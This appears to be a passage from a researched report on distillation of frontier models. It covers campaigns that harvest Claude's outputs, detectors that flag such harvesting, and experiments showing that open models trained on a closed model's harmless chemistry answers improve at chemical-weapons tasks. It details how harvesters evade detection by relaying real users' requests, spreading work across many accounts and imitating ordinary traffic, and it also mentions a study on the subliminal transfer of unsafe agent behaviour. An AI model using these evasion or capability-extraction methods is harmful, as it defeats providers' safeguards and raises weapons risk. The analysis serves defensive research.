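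Some real campaigns have been nearly this careless. Google Threat Intelligence Group identified more than 100,000 prompts in one campaign that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. One instruction specified which language the model should think in. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning, though it does not say how many legitimate requests they also flagged. Alibaba's campaign against Claude added the same prompt to every request, which forced the model to write out its reasoning before answering. According to Khilar, that shared prompt linked the accounts.

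A fixed prompt is strong evidence of harvesting only once the provider has tied it to a campaign. When it first arrives, it looks like any of the odd instructions that customers routinely send. After the provider has seen it thousands of times, a simple filter can recognise it in a single request, but the filter depends on what the provider learned from the earlier requests.

Many signs of harvesting are also too common among legitimate customers to be strong evidence of it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that every method it lists has benign uses. People ask for reasoning to check an answer, and companies routinely use one model to grade another's output. Khilar simulated small groups of ordinary accounts working through a standard set of school math problems, as a company might when comparing models. These groups set off a detector in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as actual distillation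 did.

Harvesting requests may carry subtler marks that a person would miss. Khilar had a language model rewrite school mathematics problems in the voice of real chatbot users, to test whether a harvester could produce natural-looking requests. Given one rewritten request and one genuine one, a classifier would still score the rewrite as more suspicious about 97% of the time. Only 7.9% of the rewrites passed as written by a real user.

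This is probably the best evidence that a single request can reveal a harvester, but two things weaken it considerably. The rewriting model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a well-funded laboratory would use a far better one. A pairwise test is also much easier than the provider's actual task. In the invented example, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate requests would flag 9,990 of them, along with at most 1,000 requests from harvesters.

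### Harvesting without a mark

A harvesting request need not contain any sign of its purpose, because the harvester only needs the answer and can use any wording that gets a useful one. Spam filters work fairly well on single messages because a spammer has to put the offer, the link or the lie in the message itself. When a harvesting request does contain telltale signs, they come from convenience, such as reusing a template, or from wanting something extra, such as the model's reasoning.

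Harvesters can easily give up convenience, but the model's reasoning is harder to do without, at least for some subjects. In the school arithmetic experiment in *The Distillation Game*, a small model gained far more from reasoning traces than from bare answers. A filter that forced harvesters to stop asking for reasoning could therefore make their training data much worse, even if it caught none of them. The loss may be smaller for work such as programming, because a finished program already contains most of what a student model would need to imitate.

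Some harvesters have used requests that other people wrote. The requests that Moonshot sent through its 5,380 accounts came from its own customers, who thought they were using Kimi. Moonshot showed them Claude's replies and saved at least some of the exchanges for training, according to Anthropic. These customers wanted help with their work, so their requests looked like those of ordinary users, with a likelihood ratio probably as close to 1 as a harvester can get.

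Even a relay like this might leave traces. Khilar notes that an account carrying many people's conversations could look less coherent than an account with a single user, and that a relay might forward only the most valuable requests. DeepSeek did select which requests to pass to Claude, from those of customers using certain coding tools. Khilar did not simulate relays, so nobody has shown how much such traces would help a provider detect them. In any case, the incoherence only shows up across several requests, and the selected requests are coding questions much like those from the provider's other customers.

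Harvesting is even harder to detect when the transcripts are purchased. When SenseTime bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude, the original senders may not have known that anyone would train on them. If so, they were ordinary users with no plan to harvest, and reading their requests more carefully could not have revealed one.

To get Claude's reasoning as well as its answers, Moonshot and DeepSeek sent further requests based on the exchanges they had saved. Unlike the relayed questions that came before them, these requests had an unusual purpose that a filter has some chance of recognising.

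## Dangerous capability learned from harmless outputs

A harvester who never asks about weapons might still end up with a student model that is better at explaining how to make them. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens in chemistry. The researchers collected a closed model's answers to harmless chemistry questions, trained open models on those answers, and gave the trained models tasks about chemical weapons. The best student closed about 40% of the gap between its original performance and that of an unrestricted version of its teacher. Most of the team works at Anthropic, which makes the teacher model.

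### The experiment

The students were four open models with 8 billion to 72 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The team used versions that someone had already altered to stop them refusing. Before training, these models readily answered questions about chemical weapons but answered them badly, so any improvement after training was a gain in skill.

In most runs the teacher was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The team wanted to know what student models could learn from answers that no filter should block, so it used a language model to screen out chemicals with any real relevance to weapons. A few borderline ones may have remained.

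The team tested each student before and after training on eight tasks from the 2025 paper that introduced constitutional classifiers. Most of the tasks were about making, purifying and handling chemical weapons. The team also ran a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet on them to show what the teacher could do without its safeguards.

Scoring the answers is difficult because one wrong temperature or solvent can ruin a procedure that otherwise reads well. The 2025 paper scored answers by counting technical keywords. When Kaunismaa and colleagues planted mistakes in good answers, the keyword count caught only 10.5% of them. They replaced it with a method that caught 50.9%. In this method, another language model compares an answer with several reference answers, one part of the task at a time, on a scale from 0 to 8, where 4 means the answer is as good as the references.

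Human experts on chemical weapons then judged 120 pairs of answers to four of the tasks. The new method matched their preferences 88% of the time, compared with 75% for the keyword count. Choosing the longer answer would have matched them 72% of the time, so the team also kept the models' answers to similar lengths. The scores are probably good enough to rank one model above another. They are much weaker evidence that any particular answer is correct, because the method missed about half of the mistakes.

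### What 40% of the gap means

The team measured each student's progress with a fraction:

gap recovered = (F − W) / (S − W)

W is the open model's score before training, F is its score after training, and S is the unrestricted frontier model's score. The team calculated this for each task and then averaged the results.

Suppose an open model scores 2.0 before training and the unrestricted frontier model scores 4.0 (these scores are invented). If the open model scores 2.8 after training on harmless answers, it has gained 0.8 points and closed 40% of the gap. If the frontier model had scored only 2.5, a gain of 0.2 points would also have closed 40% of the gap, but so small a gain might make no practical difference.

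The 40% figure is the share of the gap between student and teacher that the student closed. It does not mean that the student's instructions work 40% of the time, or that its owner is 40% of the way to a weapon. On a separate set of harmless syntheses, expert-checked procedures from a chemistry journal scored 4.6, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.6 and Llama scored 0.8. A student that closed 40% of the gap between Llama and Claude on those tasks would have scored about 1.5, still far below the published procedures.

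On the weapons tasks, the share of the gap recovered ranged from 24.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 38.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. The keyword count gave 61.5% for Llama 3.3 70B, but it misses nearly nine in ten mistakes, so the 38.8% figure is more reliable.

The 40% average probably also overstates how much the students improved at the chemistry that matters most. They generally improved least on the tasks about synthesis, which means making the substance itself. Other tasks called for skills useful in any laboratory, and one was mainly about safety precautions.

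### Teacher, data and subject

Within both the Anthropic and OpenAI families, the same open model improved more with each newer model tested as a source of training answers. Llama 3.3 70B, trained on harmless answers from Claude Opus 4 (released in 2025), recovered 71.1% of the gap to the unrestricted Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On one task it recovered about 180% of the gap, well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score.

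The team kept Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the upper end of the scale even when a stronger model did the teaching. The 71.1% therefore measures how far the student caught up with a 2024 model, and gives little indication of how far it remained behind Opus 4. The result is still unwelcome for providers, because the release of a better closed model was enough to improve the harvester's student at a dangerous task, without a new method or a stronger open model.

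More data also helped, but more on some tasks than others. On some, the student stopped improving after about 500 answers, while on others it was still improving at 10,000. Kaunismaa and colleagues estimated in their slides for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, that a significant gain requires about 1,000 answers.

Moonshot relayed roughly 300 times that many requests to Claude in ten days. To keep a harvester from collecting enough to train on in a subject this narrow, a provider would have to notice it within the first few thousand answers, and perhaps within the first few hundred.

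Harmless answers recovered much more of the gap when they came from the branch of chemistry closest to the weapons tasks. One set from that branch recovered 33.7%, and another about less closely related work recovered 28.6%, a difference small enough to be noise. Two sets from a more distant branch recovered only 11.2% and 7.4%.

Kaunismaa and colleagues take this decline as evidence that the students learned chemistry and did not just copy a frontier model's style, since answers about distant subjects helped much less despite having similar length and format. But presentation may explain part of the gain. In another test, the team did no training and instead put three example answers in the open model's prompt. This recovered 15.4% of the gap, and adding more examples, up to 50, barely helped. Three examples can show a model what a thorough answer looks like, but they cannot teach it much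 chemistry. The comparison is rough because the team prepared these examples somewhat differently from the main training data, but it suggests that a good part of the 38.8% came from presentation and the larger part from the subject.

### Textbooks and open teachers

Keeping answers from a harvester is only useful if the harvester can't get the same benefit elsewhere, and textbooks are the obvious alternative. When the team trained Llama 3.3 70B on open-source chemistry textbooks, its performance on the weapons tasks got slightly worse, changing by −4.6% of the gap. The textbooks' format might have caused this, so the team converted them into questions and answers and repeated the test. The change was then −1.7%, with a standard error of 2.7 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

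The team also trained each student on its own chemistry answers, which gave a small gain at best and sometimes a loss. Training on chemistry alone therefore does not explain the result. The frontier model's answers contributed something that the textbooks and the student did not.

The textbook results show that introductory texts are a poor substitute for a frontier model's answers. They do not establish the broader conclusion Kaunismaa and colleagues draw, that publicly available data is not enough to produce the effect. The textbooks covered high-school and undergraduate chemistry, and a great deal of more advanced chemistry is also public.

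None of these controls used a stronger open model as the teacher, which is the comparison that matters most for closed-model safeguards. The team had a capable open model available, since it used DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can download, to write some of the reference answers for scoring. If training Llama on DeepSeek-R1's outputs works as well as training it on Claude's, an attacker could skip the closed model, and refusals, classifiers and account bans would not stop them.

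The results on teacher strength suggest that a good open teacher would probably produce much of the gain, and that the best closed model would produce more. A closed provider's safeguards can only affect that additional gain, which shrinks when someone releases a better open model and grows when a closed developer releases a better closed one.

### Facts and skills

The team also tested whether the student models had learned specific dangerous knowledge. For four of the tasks, it compared how often Llama 3.3 70B named a correct sequence of reactions in 40 answers before training and 40 afterwards. The rate rose from zero to 11% on one task, fell from 23% to zero on another, and hardly changed on the other two.

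Kaunismaa and colleagues call the first of these results concerning, since it would mean that harmless answers had taught the model a harmful fact. But 11% of 40 is only about four answers. If training had made no difference, four correct answers among 80 would all come from the trained model by chance about 6% of the time. The drop from 23% to zero is much harder to attribute to chance, so there is stronger evidence that training on harmless chemistry made the model forget a dangerous fact than that it taught the model one.

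There is better evidence that the student became more skilled at using facts it was given. When the team supplied the correct sequence of reactions, the trained model generally used it at least as well as the untrained one did, and much better on two tasks. An attacker who already had some of the facts might therefore benefit more than one who relied on the student for everything. *Fool's Gold* (2026) also suggests that facts are harder to acquire, although it tested a different setting. Training a specially defended open model on harmless data did not restore correct hazardous details at the amounts tested.

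Nobody carried out any of the procedures in a laboratory. Even with a better written answer, an attacker would still have to obtain the materials and equipment, notice when something had gone wrong, and survive the work. Student models trained on a 2024 model's answers also fell well short of that model on most tasks. The experiment is much stronger evidence that capability can pass through harmless answers than that anyone has built a dangerous chemistry assistant this way.

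The remaining 60% of the gap becomes less reassuring as frontier models improve. Kaunismaa and colleagues point out that if a closed model far exceeded the level at which it became dangerous, a student that recovered only part of the gap could exceed that level too.

### Anthropic's claim about biology and cyber

In September 2026, Anthropic made a broader claim, saying its own distillation research had found that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cyber "even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects". The company's explanation is that reasoning copied from a frontier model improves performance on nearly every task.

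Kaunismaa's student models learned from harmless answers about a subject close to the dangerous one. Anthropic claims that the subject need not be close. If so, a harvester who collects only ordinary programming and reasoning exchanges, as most known campaigns did, could end up with a model that is more useful to a virologist who intends harm.

Anthropic published the claim without a figure, a description of the student model or an explanation of how it measured dangerous capability. The wording is also modest, since a model that "can help achieve" a capability might help a lot or hardly at all. The company has an interest in governments treating distillation as a security problem as well as a commercial one. That doesn't suggest the claim is false, but it gives readers more reason to want the numbers.

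The chemistry experiment offers the claim limited support. It shows that harmless exchanges can improve dangerous skills, but the improvement fell sharply even from one branch of chemistry to another. Harmless biology answers recovered 16.9% of the gap, but that average was raised by an unusually good result on one of the eight tasks, which was mainly about a biological weapon. That single result is a hint that harmless biology can improve dangerous biology, but it is not evidence that programming exchanges can.

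However, the experiment did not test the mechanism that Anthropic proposes. It used a few thousand answers about particular subjects, whereas the campaigns collected up to tens of millions of exchanges a month and worked hard to obtain Claude's reasoning. Training on that much reasoning might improve a student model in ways that a few thousand chemistry answers could not. The steep decline between subjects in the small experiment therefore doesn't rule out a broader effect at a larger scale.

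The claim is easier to believe for cyber than for biology. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing and debugging one, so a harvester who collects good programming answers is already collecting closely related material. Even so, when Zhipu wanted cyber capabilities for its next model, it built security challenges and collected a frontier model's solutions to them, which suggests its staff did not expect general coding material to be enough.

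Biology depends more on knowing particular facts, and reasoning skill does not supply facts a model has never learned. Reasoning skill could help a model make better use of papers its owner provides, as Kaunismaa's trained student model did with the reaction sequences. In their slides, Kaunismaa and colleagues list biology as an open question because it may require more knowledge than the chemistry they tested.

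Research on subliminal learning does not directly support Anthropic's claim, because it concerns a teacher model's traits rather than its abilities. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student model can pick up its teacher's liking for owls from unrelated data. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports the same for a tendency towards unsafe actions, such as deleting files. Neither paper shows that unrelated data can teach a model virology or how to break into a network.

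### What a content filter can still deny

Kaunismaa's team also tried to train a student on answers from a system with strong filters, the demonstration version of the 2025 constitutional classifiers. The filters stopped them at first, but only by refusing 99.92% of the team's harmless chemistry questions. The system even refused a question about the easiest and safest chemical to make. The team then used a different set of harmless questions, and the system answered enough of them to train on. The resulting student recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% for a student trained on harmless answers from the same model without the classifiers.

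Based on these figures, the classifiers gave no protection once the harvester found harmless questions that they allowed. The early refusals were the kind of error Anthropic has since worked to reduce, because such errors also affect chemistry students and soapmakers. A more accurate classifier would presumably allow more of the harmless questions.

The filters were better at blocking the dangerous material itself. To estimate how much this material helped, Kaunismaa and colleagues trained one student on answers about chemical weapons from a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet and another on harmless answers collected in a similar way. The student trained on the weapons answers recovered 50.9% of the gap, and the other recovered 33.7%. A perfect filter that let a harvester collect only harmless answers would therefore have removed about a third of the gain.

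The one-third figure probably understates how much such a filter protects. The team removed every answer that mentioned a chemical used in its test tasks, so that the student could not memorise the solutions. A real attacker would keep those answers and value them most. Against a small group seeking one particular weapon, blocking those few answers may be the most useful thing a filter does.

A better teacher can outweigh that protection. The 71.1% that Llama recovered from Opus 4's harmless answers is well above the 50.9% it recovered from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's weapons answers. Even if a provider's filter stayed perfect from one release to the next, students could become more capable because the permitted answers had improved.

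A filter for dangerous content is therefore not enough. A provider could extend it to the harmless subjects nearest to the dangerous ones. Kaunismaa and colleagues consider the sharp decline between subjects somewhat promising for defenders, since only a few subjects would need restricting. The restrictions would shut out people with ordinary reasons to ask about those subjects, unless the provider gave vetted customers access, which the researchers also suggest. This approach depends on the decline holding for large-scale harvesting. If Anthropic is right that general reasoning carries over to biology and cyber, there is no small set of neighbouring subjects to restrict, and the provider would have to detect the harvesting instead.

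## Detecting harvesting from the queries of many accounts

Harvesting is easier to recognise in thousands of requests than in one. A harvester wants particular material, so its requests tend to concentrate on different subjects from other customers' requests. A provider can look for that difference in one customer's requests, in a batch from many customers, or in a group of accounts whose requests change subject together.

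### One customer at a time

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early method for monitoring individual customers of image classifiers, models that only sort pictures into categories. People who copied such models at the time sent them many artificial pictures, made by altering real ones in controlled steps. PRADA measures the distance between each new picture and the most similar earlier one from the same customer in the same category. These distances roughly follow a bell curve for ordinary customers, but they bunched around a few values for the copiers. Once PRADA has recorded more than 100 distances for a customer, it uses a standard statistical test to check how well they fit a bell curve and raises an alarm if the fit is too poor.

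The paper's detailed results are weaker than its summary, which claims that PRADA detected every earlier attack with no false positives. On a road-sign classifier, the setting that produced no false alarms missed one of the four attacks. A stricter setting caught it, but also raised many false alarms when the team simulated a car photographing the same sign repeatedly as it drove closer. Every later detector has the same problem, because innocent queries can also be unusually alike.

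PRADA also depended on the methods people used to copy models in 2018. *D-ADD* (2025) found it insensitive to later methods that use ordinary pictures. When Liu and colleagues applied the original PRADA to text, it flagged 51.6% of legitimate customers' query streams and 49.0% of harvesters', so its alarms did not help distinguish the two groups.

Even a monitor designed for text would struggle to detect a campaign that spreads its requests over many accounts. Khilar simulated campaigns of 50 accounts that sent about 1,640 queries a week in total, or 33 per account, no more than a typical user sent. Monitors that judged one account at a time caught these campaigns in at most 1% of weeks. At 33 queries a week, PRADA would need more than three weeks to collect enough distances to start its test.

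### Comparing batches of traffic

Liu and colleagues' own detector does not need to know which account sent a query. A small language model converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that queries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The detector then compares a batch of 1,500 new queries with batches of past legitimate ones, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

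MMD² = (average similarity within batch X) + (average similarity within batch Y) − 2 × (average similarity between X and Y)

If both batches contain the same mix of subjects, a query resembles the other batch about as much as its own, and MMD² is close to zero. For illustration, suppose all three averages are 0.5. MMD² is then 0.5 + 0.5 − 1, or zero. If the new batch concentrates on a few subjects, the average similarity among its own queries might rise to 0.7 and their average similarity to past traffic might fall to 0.4. MMD² is then 0.5 + 0.7 − 0.8, or 0.4.

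The team set the alarm threshold by comparing 1,000 pairs of legitimate batches and taking the value that 95% of the results stayed below. The detector compares each new batch with 20 legitimate ones and averages the results. With a single comparison, it wrongly flagged 5.3% of legitimate batches, about the 5% expected from that threshold. Averaging 20 comparisons reduced this to 0.3%.

The team tested the detector on 14 pairings of attackers' queries with legitimate ones. It flagged every batch in which attackers had sent at least a quarter of the queries, 93.7% of batches when their share was 10%, and 59% when it was 5%. One rival method flagged 70.5% of batches at the 5% share, but it also flagged 14.2% of legitimate batches.

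A false-alarm rate of 0.3% of batches is low enough to be practical. A provider that received a million requests a day would divide them into about 667 batches and investigate two false alarms. Smaller batches would not work as well. In a test on five of the pairings, cutting the batch from 1,500 queries to 100 reduced detection at the 5% share from 74.4% to 1.2%.

But in 13 of the 14 pairings, the legitimate queries came from research datasets such as film reviews, news articles or reading-comprehension questions. A batch of encyclopaedia text is easy to tell from a batch of film reviews, and no real provider's traffic is so uniform. The detector did much worse when the two sources were similar. When the legitimate queries came from one set of reading-comprehension questions, it flagged only 4% of batches in which 5% of the queries were encyclopaedia-based, and about 61% of batches in which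 10% were.

The remaining pairing compared queries meant to extract a model's medical knowledge with medical questions from real chatbot users. It is the closest that either this study or Khilar's comes to dual-use biology. The detector raised no false alarms and flagged every batch in which harvesting queries made up 10% of the total. When they made up 5%, it flagged 46.7% of batches on average, but the result varied so widely between the three runs that the average means little. These results are encouraging for a provider worried about a specialist subject, because the legitimate users were also asking about medicine.

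The detector also needs a record of past traffic that contains no harvesting, which a provider that missed earlier harvesting does not have. When harvesters' queries made up 1% of the supposedly legitimate record, detection at the 5% share fell from 59.7% to 31%. When they made up 5% of the record, the detector flagged 62.7% of legitimate batches.

Khilar ran a version of the MMD test on real chatbot traffic, week by week. The alarm was meant to go off in 1% of cases without a campaign, but it went off in 11.6%. It caught 60% of simulated campaigns that collected mathematics and 32% of those that collected code. The extra false alarms probably occurred because people's interests change from week to week. Liu and colleagues drew their reference and test batches at random from the same datasets, which removes any such change, so the low false-alarm rate they measured probably would not hold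 on a live service without frequent recalibration.

An alarm about a mixed batch also leaves the provider with 1,500 queries and no list of accounts to ban.

### Finding accounts that move together

Khilar's main detector produces such a list using only the text of the queries. Providers often have other evidence, such as the request metadata and infrastructure indicators that led Anthropic to MiniMax, but Khilar assumes the harvester has removed it. The study used WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations, and treated each internet address as one account. Khilar planted simulated campaigns in this traffic and ran the detector once for each week.

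The detector first embeds every query, as Liu and colleagues' does. It then has to summarise each account, which may have sent ten queries or several hundred. Khilar's method resembles laying 300 waves across the space of embeddings, each with its own direction and width. For each wave, every query contributes an arrow of length one, whose angle depends on where the query falls on the wave. The detector adds up the account's arrows:

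ρ(ω) = Σ e^(−i ω·φ(x))

Here the sum runs over the account's queries x, φ(x) is a query's embedding, and ω identifies the wave. If an account keeps returning to one subject, its arrows point in similar directions and add up to a long arrow, whereas the arrows of an account with scattered interests mostly cancel. The 300 totals together form the account's fingerprint.

Some subjects are always popular, and an interest in them is no reason for suspicion. The detector therefore compares each fingerprint with the traffic of the previous four weeks:

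y = C^(−1/2) (ρ − nμ) / √n

The account sent n queries, μ is the average contribution of one query in those four weeks, and C describes how much these contributions usually vary. Subtracting nμ removes what an ordinary account with the same number of queries would have produced. The other terms put all accounts on the same scale, so an account does not stand out merely for sending many queries.

Next the detector compares every pair of accounts. It removes the drift that all accounts share that week and calculates

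similarity(a, b) = (y_a · y_b) / (|y_a| |y_b|)

The result is close to 1 if both accounts differ from ordinary traffic in the same way, and close to 0 if their differences are unrelated. The detector sets each account's similarity to itself to zero, which Khilar calls hollowing. Without this step, a single user who asked only about chemistry homework could dominate the calculation and hide a group.

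The detector gives each account a weight by calculating the leading eigenvector of the table of similarities. Accounts that closely resemble many others get the largest weights. The candidate group is the smallest set of accounts whose weights add up to half of the total.

The detector gives this group a score for concentrating on a broad subject and subtracts a score for sending near-duplicates. Ordinary groups often paste the same text, so the subtraction lowers their scores. In tests, the subtraction helped mainly because week-to-week changes in traffic affect both scores and largely cancel out. Khilar had expected it to help because harvesters avoid duplicates, but the tests contradicted this.

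Finally, the provider needs a score at which to raise the alarm. Khilar ran the same procedure on earlier weeks and set the alarm at the score that only 1% of the results exceeded. The comparison has to use whole, real weeks, because shuffling users together into artificial weeks broke up naturally formed groups and gave misleading thresholds. The thresholds also have to be recent, because an alarm set once, on early weeks, went off in 12% of later cases that had no campaign.

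### Benign coordination

Even when nobody is harvesting, some groups of ordinary users behave alike without conspiring (benign coordination). Hundreds of students ask about the same homework before a deadline, and a company's staff paste the same template from several accounts. The alarm threshold has to be high enough that such groups rarely trigger it, so the detector can catch a campaign only if the campaign's accounts are more alike than the most similar group of ordinary users.

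The height of this barrier depends on the provider's legitimate customers, so it can change even if harvesters do nothing. Khilar measured it by comparing the strongest shared pattern in real weeks of traffic with the strongest in weeks whose queries had been shuffled between accounts. In the traffic used to develop the detector, the real pattern was 1.14 times as strong as the shuffled one, so users were hardly more coordinated than by chance. In a later period of the same service, it was 2.22 times as strong.

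A group of ordinary users can behave exactly like a harvesting campaign, which limits how often a test can catch a campaign. If the chance of a group doing so in a given week is π and the accepted false-alarm rate is α, the test can catch the campaign in at most α/π of weeks.

Suppose that α is 1% and π is 5%. In 10,000 weeks without a campaign, about 500 contain a group of users who behave just like one, and the provider accepts 100 false alarms. Even if all 100 fall in those 500 weeks, the test goes off in only 20% of them. The test can't distinguish these weeks from weeks with a real campaign, so it goes off in at most 20% of those too. The provider can raise this limit only by accepting more false alarms or finding other evidence that distinguishes such groups of users from real campaigns.

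### How long detection takes

The 20% limit applies to a single week. A campaign that continues for months gives the provider more chances, and the evidence accumulates. The formula used earlier for single requests, ln(1/α) / D, also gives the average number of weeks a provider needs. Here α is the chance that it will ever wrongly conclude that a campaign is under way, and D compares the weekly results with and without one:

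D = Σ p₁(s) × ln(p₁(s) / p₀(s))

The sum runs over the possible results s of a week's test, p₁(s) is the probability of each result during a campaign, and p₀(s) is its probability without one.

The test in the previous example goes off in 20% of weeks with a campaign and 1% of weeks without one, so D is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.01) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.99), or about 0.43. For α of 1%, ln(1/α) is about 4.6, so the provider would need about 4.6/0.43, or 11, weeks on average to detect a campaign.

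Khilar concludes that imitating ordinary users delays detection but does not prevent it, as long as some difference remains. This is mathematically correct, but detection can come too late to be useful. If the test is triggered in 2% of campaign weeks instead of 20%, D falls to about 0.004 and the average wait rises to more than 22 years. As with single requests, the formula also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, which they would not be if a company ran the same template every Monday.

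False alarms would add up if a provider skipped this arithmetic and acted on the first weekly alarm. In Khilar's later traffic, that rule produced a false alarm within 16 weeks in a quarter of the runs without a campaign. A stricter rule that kept the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1% took about three weeks to flag even an obvious campaign. Under that rule, each week can add only limited evidence because the detector has a limited number of past weeks to compare it with.

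### What the detectors caught

Khilar developed the detectors on 24 weeks of traffic, then froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks that had not been used in any decision. The table shows how often each detector caught a campaign of 50 accounts collecting mathematics problems. Every alarm had a target false-alarm rate of 1%. A window is one week's accounts or a sample of them.

| Detector | Weeks | Campaigns detected | Campaign-free windows wrongly flagged |
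|---|---|---|---|
| One account at a time | Development | 1% or less | 5.3% |
| Whole batch (MMD test of Liu and colleagues) | Development | 60% | 11.6% |
| Group test without hollowing | Development | 93% | 0.7% |
| Group test without hollowing | Unseen | 86% | 1.8% |
| Group test with hollowing | Unseen | 100% | 1.9% |
| Group test with several candidate groups | Unseen | 97% | 1.9% |

The group tests clearly beat the alternatives, and the results on unseen weeks make it unlikely that Khilar had merely tuned them to the development data. The exact percentages are less certain because seventeen weeks is a small sample. A detector that misses 16% of campaign weeks in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of catching the campaign in all 17. The false alarm rate is also uncertain, since the false alarms came from only two or three of the weeks.

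The group test without hollowing did well on mathematics because the campaign concentrated on a subject that ordinary users seldom raised. It detected 62% of campaigns that collected code, but only 1% of those that collected answers on a broad range of subjects. If Anthropic is right that general reasoning data can improve a student model's dangerous skills, a harvester could improve those skills through broad collection, which this test almost never detected.

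The test detects a change of subject shared across accounts, whatever the reason. It caught campaigns that used human-written problems more often than those that used model-generated ones, and it could not distinguish either kind from a company's benchmark run. Khilar therefore recommends that a person review each alarm before the provider acts on it.

When the test without hollowing did raise an alarm, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts, or about 6 to 16 out of 50. Banning those would leave most of the campaign's accounts active.

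Detection works better when the provider already knows some of a campaign's accounts. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar recovered 96% to 100% of them by adding the accounts whose queries were most similar to theirs, although this test assumed that the provider knew how many accounts to look for. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) instead uses the timing of requests to extend a partial list of accounts.

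A provider can also test a flagged group of accounts by slowing it down in randomly chosen weeks and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this exposed every campaign that shifted its work to accounts the provider had not yet flagged. However, it also gave a false alarm in 82% to 98% of runs with an innocent team that shared its work between accounts. The experiment took 12 weeks, during which the provider would be giving legitimate customers worse service.

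Liu et al. and Khilar both found that harvesters could make a detector less effective by adapting to it. In Khilar's worst case, this cut detection from 89% of weeks to none.

### What the student learned anyway

A campaign that escapes detection succeeds only if the student model learns from the data collected. Khilar therefore trained a small student, SmolLM2-360M, on the questions and answers each campaign would have collected, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The student solved 3.5% of the problems before training. Training on data from an undisguised mathematics campaign raised its score by 7.5 points with 1,000 answers, 10.4 points with 3,000 and 15.9 points with 10,000.

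In this experiment, campaigns that escaped every detector improved the model trained on their data much less than undisguised campaigns did. With at most 3,000 queries, the best of them raised the model's score by 4.4 points, or 42% of the gain from 3,000 undisguised queries.

That result depends heavily on the student model. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a slightly larger model, could already solve about a third of the problems. It gained 9.8 points from the first 100 answers and nothing more from 900, probably because it was learning how to present its answers rather than how to do arithmetic. Disguising the campaign did not measurably reduce its gain. A harvester who starts with a capable open model may therefore lose much less than 58% of the gain, at least for skills the model partly has.

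Even an early alarm may achieve little. The group tests typically caught the undisguised campaign in its first week, but by the end of that week it had collected 1,640 answers, enough to raise the student's score by 8.8 points. The stricter rule takes three weeks, by which time the gain was 12.7 points. Kaunismaa and colleagues estimated that about 1,000 answers are enough for a significant gain in chemistry. If that estimate holds, a weekly monitor would be too late to stop a narrow campaign of even this modest size, though it could still stop one that needed millions of exchanges.

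### Larger services and relayed requests

In the tests on unseen weeks, the 50 campaign accounts were hidden among a few hundred. They made up 14% to 50% of the accounts across Khilar's main tests. On a service with 100,000 active accounts, the same 50 accounts would make up 0.05%.

Khilar combined accounts from different weeks into populations of up to 10,000 to approximate a larger service. The test without hollowing caught every campaign whose accounts made up 20% of the population and none whose accounts made up 0.5%. No detector was usable when the share was 2.5% or less, because each one either raised too many false alarms or found too few campaigns.

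The detector missed the campaign in these larger populations because it chose the wrong group of accounts to score. Among thousands of accounts, there were several groups of ordinary users whose members resembled one another more closely than the campaign's accounts did. When Khilar specified the campaign's accounts as the group to score, their score exceeded the alarm level at every population size. Scoring up to 20 candidate groups instead of one found 93% to 100% of undisguised campaigns, but only with an alarm level set using the test data itself, which a provider could not do. With a realistic alarm level, the false-alarm rate was 5% instead of 1%.

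Dividing the customers into smaller populations does not help if it separates the campaign's accounts. When each small population contained only one of these accounts, every detector failed in all 352 tests.

The 5,380 accounts in Moonshot's campaign would make up 2.5% of a service with about 215,000 active accounts, and the largest AI services have far more. The comparison is rough because Khilar kept the campaign at 50 accounts throughout, and thousands of accounts with a common interest should leave a stronger pattern. Nobody outside the providers can say how much stronger, or how much benign coordination it would have to stand out from.

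A more basic advantage of Moonshot's requests is that real users wrote them. If groups of legitimate accounts with the same pattern appear every week, π is 1 and α/π equals α. A detector limited to false alarms in 1% of weeks could then catch the campaign in at most 1% of weeks, no better than raising alarms at random. It is still unknown whether relayed requests match ordinary ones that closely.

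### How far the evidence reaches

WildChat records consumers talking to a chatbot, while most harvesting that providers have described used automated access. Business customers who send templated requests through an API may well be more coordinated than consumers, which would make harvesting harder to detect. Internet addresses are also a crude stand-in for accounts, because an office can share one address and one person can use several.

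The measurements of what the student learned are even narrower, covering one subject (mathematics), one small student model that lacked the skill, and answers taken from existing datasets instead of a live frontier model. The test had 400 problems, so the 4.4-point gain amounts to about 18 more correct answers. Mathematics is convenient because anyone can check the answers, but the results give little indication of how many virology or hacking answers a student would need.

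A campaign collecting virology answers might stand out more than one collecting mathematics answers, since few ordinary users ask about virology. But the legitimate users who do ask include members of the same laboratory working on the same problem at the same time. Liu and colleagues' medical test suggests that detection is possible within a specialist subject, but it did not involve dangerous biology or coordinated groups of legitimate researchers.

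Khilar's study is a preprint by a single independent researcher. Of the 184 predictions Khilar recorded before the experiments, 75 succeeded, 30 succeeded in part, 74 failed and 5 could not be tested. Publishing the failures makes the study more credible, but the number of failures also shows how poorly intuition predicts what these detectors will do on new traffic. Khilar released the code, including a script that a provider could run on its own records to measure how coordinated its legitimate customers are.

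## Linking accounts through payment, network and timing data

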